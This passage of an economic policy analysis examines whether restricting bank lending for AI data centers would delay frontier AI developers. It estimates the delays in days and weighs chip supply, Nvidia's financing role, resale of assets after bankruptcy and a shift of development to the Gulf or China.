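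The autumn's credit tightening is an early test of reallocation. On November 17, about a week after banks were reported to be turning away AI deals, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%. It also expected $130 billion of revenue in the current quarter, 12% more than in the last one (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Nvidia probably would not have raised its forecast if lenders' caution had left it with many unsold chips. But this is only a forecast, and Nvidia badly wanted to reassure investors because its chief executive had resigned five days earlier. The quarter it had just reported ended before lenders pulled back.

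The shortage may ease over the next two years. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that Nvidia has paid to reserve capacity at six suppliers and that the extra output should arrive in 2027 and 2028. TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity by 2028, from about 130,000 to 260,000 wafers a month. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) still forecasts that packaging will remain a bottleneck until at least 2028. Doubling over two years means capacity grows 41% a year, much more slowly than spending, which doubles every year, although newer chips get more computing out of each wafer.

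Feeley expects the opposite, a surplus of chips in 2027 alongside a continuing shortage of power. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya also expects some computing capacity to be stranded that year. If they are right, a lending limit imposed in late 2027 would cut total computing much more than the same limit would today.

### From lost computing to lost time

A limit takes time to affect a developer's whole stock of chips, and the delays in the first table apply once it has done so. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and plans to buy another 100,000 this year. A 17% cut in those purchases leaves it with 183,000 at the end of the year instead of 200,000. At its normal rate of growth, it would reach 200,000 about 47 days late.

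The next year it plans to buy 200,000 chips and gets 166,000. It then has 349,000 in total instead of 400,000 and is 72 days behind. The delay keeps growing until it levels off at the table's 98 days, because the developer's computing power is again doubling every year.

The delay would keep growing only if the limit tightened relative to what developers wanted to spend, as a fixed dollar cap would. Reuters reports that Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $250 billion of debt in 2026 and $420 billion in 2027. A cap at the 2026 level would remove 40% of the borrowing expected for 2027, and probably more the year after. If such a cap slowed the growth of a developer's computing capacity from 2-fold to 1.8-fold a year, the developer would have 27% less than planned after three years and would need more than six extra months to reach the planned level.

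These delays account only for computing, but a developer can also make progress with better methods. If computing doubles and methods become 2.8 times more efficient each year, as in the earlier estimate, their combined effect grows 5.6-fold a year. A 17% loss of computing then sets the developer back about 40 days instead of 98.

AI systems that do research could weaken the link further. If they doubled the pace of improvement, a year would bring two years' worth of better methods, or a 7.8-fold gain. The same loss of computing would then cause a delay of about 25 days. This possibility isn't remote, since Anthropic has warned investors that AI may soon speed up its research dramatically.

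But those AI researchers run on chips, as do the experiments that test new methods, and Anthropic uses about two thirds of its computing for research. If every improvement in methods depended on computing, the research programme would slip by the full 98 days, however fast it was moving. The actual delay is probably between 25 and 98 days, and nobody appears to have published an estimate that would narrow that range for a limit on credit.

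Delaying the leading developers can also delay the frontier by a shorter time. Suppose Google's models are two months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a limit on lending delays the other two by three months without affecting Google. Google would take the lead, and the frontier would be delayed by two months. If Google bought the chips the others couldn't afford, the delay would be even shorter.

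### The case that the frontier would slow

Independent labs are the best reason to expect financial restraint to affect the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic are both at the frontier, and both rely on data centers that other companies borrow money to build. OpenAI's computing bill exceeds its revenue, and unlike Google, it has no other business to cover the gap.

OpenAI's suppliers may not make up the difference. Epoch AI's optimism about financing depends on their continued support, but Nvidia has started to carry less of the risk. Feeley puts Nvidia's guarantees of OpenAI's leases in Ohio at up to $105 billion, more than twice OpenAI's annual revenue. Dina reports that in August Nvidia scaled back its commitment to OpenAI's lease there because its finance chief, Colette Kress, had become sceptical of the deal. Kress is now interim chief executive, and start-ups expect her to cut back further.

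That would matter well beyond OpenAI. Nvidia took part in 129 venture deals over the past year, up from 49 in 2023, and those deals made up 27% of the value of venture deals worldwide. Its filings also list $36 billion of promises to support cloud companies. Nvidia grew cautious in the same few months as the banks, so the replacement rate in a real tightening could be closer to the bottom of the table's ranges. A lender that wants Nvidia's guarantee before lending to a neocloud may withdraw as soon as Nvidia does.

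The argument is weaker for Anthropic, whose $264 billion of cash and credit after its listing could protect it for years. It is also weaker while chips are scarce. A limit could still delay OpenAI by months while its competitors carried on.

### The case that development would move

In October, Huang told neocloud executives to collect payment from their customers in advance and reportedly added, "I could just give all this capacity to Elon! Elon wants it." If Nvidia can replace a customer that easily, a bank that refuses the customer a loan does not reduce the number of chips in use.

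Bankruptcy does not destroy a data center either. Feeley expects hyperscalers, sovereign funds and other companies with good credit to buy powered sites for a fraction of what they cost, and compares the sites to the fibre-optic networks of the 1990s. Global Crossing, which built one of those networks, said it had cost more than $15 billion. In 2003 a Singaporean state-linked company paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business, whose cables still worked. That price values the whole business, including its remaining debt, at about $600 million, or 4% of the network's cost. Because they would pay less for data centers, new owners could supply computing for less than the original owners could.

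The comparison with fibre-optic cable fits buildings and power connections better than chips. The cable was still useful years after the crash, while a chip that spends two years in a bankruptcy dispute loses much of its value. And if developers never start building a site, no one can take it over. A long limit on lending could therefore reduce the computing power available in 2029, even if its only effect in 2027 was to change who owned it.

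Feeley and Musk were describing lenders who had become cautious, not a policy to slow AI. The closest thing to an official view is the OCC and FDIC's conclusion that their 2013 guidance pushed risky loans out of banks. That supports the claim that lending moves, but it doesn't show whether frontier AI development would move too.

Hyperscalers can continue without moving. Lenders already charge them more. Reuters reports that the interest spread on their ten-year debt has widened by about 0.5 percentage points this year, compared with 0.2 points for strong industrial companies outside AI. On the $420 billion of debt that Goldman expects next year, the extra 0.3 points would cost about $1.3 billion a year, which is less than Amazon alone makes from its operations in three days.

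### How far development could move abroad

Gulf funds and Chinese developers would clearly benefit from a Western limit on finance, since it would hardly restrict their own money. But both would still need chips, and American export rules limit their supply.

Those export rules are now changing what banks will finance. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms about American chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, an Asian operator owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) ("Is the AI business cooling?") reports that banks are holding back large loans for Asian data centers because the new rules could hurt their customers. Lenders had provided more than $49 billion to data-center companies in the region since 2023. So a limit on American finance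 wouldn't simply send borrowers to Asia, where the chip rules have made lenders nervous too.

Gulf investors can fund AI development without moving it to the Gulf. MGX already buys American labs' shares and data centers, so a Western limit on financing would probably give Gulf governments more influence over American labs before it moved any large training runs to Abu Dhabi.

China's gain would be harder to measure. At the top of the range, a Western limit would delay American developers by about five months, longer than the four-month average lag Epoch AI reports for the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. China still might not take the lead, because its labs learn from American models and would have less to learn from if the frontier slowed, and their own access to chips is getting worse. But if the United States lifted its chip rules while restricting its developers' finance,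 Chinese companies could buy many of the chips that American borrowers had given up, since Alibaba and Tencent have the money to do so.
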